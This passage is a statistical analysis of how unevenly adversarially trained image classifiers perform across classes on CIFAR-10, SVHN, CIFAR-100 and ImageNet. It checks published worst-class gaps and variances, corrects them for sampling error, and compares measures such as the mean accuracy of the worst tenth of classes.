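On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 gives worst-class accuracy 5 to 7 points higher than PGD training in these two architectures. On SVHN, its worst-class accuracy is 2.9 points lower in the smaller network and 0.6 points higher in the larger one, although its average is higher in both. Its advantage for the weakest class may therefore be specific to CIFAR-10. Using the larger network on SVHN raises accuracy on the worst digit by 2.5 to 6.0 points but barely changes the average. All six results appear to come from single training runs.

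The averages need some caution because the ten digits in the first table average 45.4% under attack, not the reported 53.6%. Weighting the digits by their frequency in the test set raises the average only to about 48%. The rest of the difference is hard to explain, since both tables give 26.3% for the worst digit.

### How many classes do the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet gaps cover?

A gap of 44 points on CIFAR-100 looks too small. In Ahn's study, the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-9 ranged from 0% to 65% across classes, a gap of 65 points. The clean accuracy of a standard ResNet-9 ranged from 39% to 91%, a gap of 52 points, compared with 30 in the study by Tian and colleagues.

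Tian and colleagues plotted training curves for 12 randomly chosen classes from each of the two large datasets. They do not state whether the gaps in their summary table cover the same 12, but their published variances allow a check. The next table gives the gap expected if class accuracies followed a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the square root of the published variance.

| Model | Standard deviation | Expected gap, 12 classes | Expected gap, all classes | Reported gap |
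|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, standard | 10.8 | 35 | 54 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 14.6 | 48 | 73 | 44 |
| ImageNet, standard | 22.4 | 73 | near 100 | 68 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 25.2 | 82 | near 100 | 78 |

All four reported gaps fit 12 classes much better than the full list.

The variances seem to cover more than 12 classes. With 50 test images per ImageNet class, every accuracy is a multiple of 2 points, so the variance of 12 accuracies is a multiple of 1/36. The nearest multiples to the reported 501.70 are 501.69 and 501.72, so that figure cannot come from 12 classes. Most likely the variances describe the whole dataset and the gaps describe only a sample of classes. If so, the variances are better evidence, and the gaps across all classes are wider than the published ones.

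### CIFAR-100 classes with almost no robustness

The worst CIFAR-100 class often has a measured robust accuracy of 0%. Pethick and colleagues report this alongside an average of 28%, and Ahn reports the same worst-class result under both PGD training and TRADES.

Equally robust classes could not produce this result by chance. If all 100 had a true accuracy of 28%, the worst would typically measure about 17%. But a class with zero correct out of 100 could still have a true accuracy as high as 7% (at 95% confidence, allowing for its being the worst of 100 classes).

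Neither paper counts the classes with near-zero robust accuracy, but Ahn's averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If class accuracies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, about 15 of the 100 classes fall below 5% robust accuracy with PGD training and about 19 with TRADES. The real numbers could differ by several classes because the shape of the distribution is assumed.

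The attack narrows the gap because so many classes have accuracy close to zero. The PGD-trained model's clean accuracy ranges from 1% to 87% across classes, a gap of 86 points, which falls to 65 under attack. The weakest class can lose at most about one point, while the strongest can lose far more. On CIFAR-10, where average accuracy is higher, the same attack budget widens the gap.

Ahn also averaged robust accuracy within each of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, across eight variants of adversarial training. Seven superclasses are below 13%: small mammals, people, large carnivores, reptiles, aquatic mammals, large omnivores and herbivores, and non-insect invertebrates. The other 13 are above 19%, with natural outdoor scenes, fruit and vegetables, and flowers the highest. Each superclass has 500 test images, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 2 points or less, and the gap between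 the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

The people superclass, which had a low score, consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women. Benz and colleagues' model often confused these classes with one another, so many of the errors may be mistakes such as labelling a boy as a man. For most uses, this matters less than labelling a person as an object.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a fast form of adversarial training, which crafts the training images with a single FGSM step from a random start. They tested the model with 50 steps of PGD. In their sample of 12 classes, the gap grew during training and reached up to 80 points.

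That figure alone doesn't show that adversarial training widened the gap, because the standard model's gap was already 68 points. With 50 test images per class, the standard error is up to about 7 points for the standard model's gap and 6 points for the adversarially trained model's, so the 10-point increase could be due to chance. The increase in variance from 502 to 637 squared points is stronger evidence if it covers all 1,000 classes.

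Benz and colleagues compared two publicly available ResNet-50 models, one standard and one robust. The models were strong and weak on similar classes, and the robust model's classes deviated more from its average. This is consistent with a modest widening of the gap, but the results appear to describe clean accuracy, and the paper charts them without giving the range. Tian and colleagues apparently published the only figure in this literature for the range across classes of a standard ImageNet model, and it probably covers just 12 classes.

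The newest class-wise results on ImageNet come from the attack-free scores of Shah and colleagues. Their five adversarially trained models have gaps of 1.13 to 1.23 on a scale that ends at 1.25. With 50 images per class, their worst-case formula gives a margin of error of 0.82 for the gap, so even the smallest gap is well above what sampling error could produce. One class has the lowest score in three of the models, and another has the highest in all five. These models are unequally robust across classes, but without a standard model for comparison, we can't tell whether adversarial training caused the inequality.

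### Subtracting chance from the variance

Chance alone would produce a gap of about 25 points on CIFAR-100 and 45 on ImageNet. Subtracting this from a measured gap would overcorrect, because real differences and chance combine by adding their variances, at least approximately, rather than their gaps.

For a class with measured accuracy aᵢ (in percent) and n test images, chance contributes about aᵢ(100 − aᵢ)/(n − 1) squared points. Averaging this over the classes requires only the average accuracy ā and the measured variance V, which gives

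corrected variance = V − ( ā(100 − ā) − V ) / (n − 1)

Take Ahn's standard model, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 12.7 points. The measured variance is 12.7² = 161, and ā(100 − ā) is 69.4 × 30.6 = 2,124. Chance contributes (2,124 − 161)/99, or about 20, which leaves 141. The same steps for the other models give:

| Model and test images | Average | Measured variance | From chance | Corrected variance | Corrected standard deviation |
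|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 69.4 | 161 | 20 | 141 | 11.9 |
| PGD training, clean | 49.6 | 467 | 21 | 446 | 21.1 |
| PGD training, attacked | 22.3 | 306 | 14 | 292 | 17.1 |
| TRADES, clean | 47.7 | 299 | 22 | 277 | 16.6 |
| TRADES, attacked | 19.6 | 268 | 13 | 254 | 16.0 |

Chance accounts for an eighth of the variance in the first row and less than a tenth in the others. On clean images, PGD training still triples the variance and TRADES doubles it, so small test sets don't explain the widening on CIFAR-100. Chance also inflates the gap much less than the figure of 25 points suggests. It raises the standard deviation in the first row by about 7%, from 11.9 to 12.7, and would widen the expected gap by the same proportion.

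Tian and colleagues do not give the average accuracies that the formula needs, but the contribution of chance is largest when ā is 50%, so we can calculate an upper bound. On ImageNet, chance can explain at most 41 of the 502 squared points of variance for the standard model and 38 of the 637 for the adversarially trained one. If the variances cover all classes, the corrected variance is therefore at least 19% higher for the adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, where the measured variances are 116 and 213, it is at least 64% higher. The correction does not cover variation between training runs.

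### Measures for many classes

The table shows the values several measures of inequality would take if every class had a true accuracy of 50%, so an ideal measure would be zero.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best class minus worst class | 25 | 45 |
| Average minus worst class | 12.5 | 23 |
| Average minus mean of the worst tenth | 9 | 12 |
| 90th percentile minus 10th percentile | 13 | 18 |
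| Standard deviation | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected standard deviation | about 0 | about 0 |

The last four rows hardly depend on the number of classes. They differ between the datasets because ImageNet has half as many test images per class.

The mean of the worst tenth is a compromise between the average and the single worst class. Pethick and colleagues use the worst fifth in the same way and connect their approach to conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a distribution. With the class accuracies sorted from lowest to highest, it is

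T(q) = the mean of the lowest q · C accuracies

where C is the number of classes and q the chosen fraction. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at q = 1/C it is the worst class. It also has a practical interpretation. Suppose an adversary can choose how often each class appears, but cannot make any class more than 1/q times as common as before. T(q) is the lowest average accuracy the adversary can cause. For the worst tenth, the limit is ten times the usual frequency.

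Worst-class accuracy is too coarse to rank models on CIFAR-100. Of the eight adversarially trained models Ahn compares, seven have a worst class at 0% and the eighth has one at 1%. Accuracy on the worst tenth of classes leaves more room for differences between models, but perhaps not much, since the beta distribution used above puts it at only about 2% for the PGD-trained model. For models this weak, it would also be useful to report the number of classes below a stated accuracy, such as 5%.

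Selecting the weakest classes and measuring them on the same images makes them look weaker than they are. To avoid this, one can select the weakest tenth of classes on one half of the test set and measure their accuracy on the other half, whose sampling errors are independent. On ImageNet, the second half would contain 2,500 images of the 100 selected classes, enough for a standard error of about 1 point.

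A user who depends on one class can't rely on any of these averages. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a street-sign recogniser that is 99% accurate on average but never recognises a stop sign. This could happen with 100 equally common signs if the other 99 were always recognised. If the user chooses the class before testing, its measured accuracy has sampling error but no selection bias. With 50 images the standard error is still up to 7 points, and collecting more test images of stop signs would reduce it.
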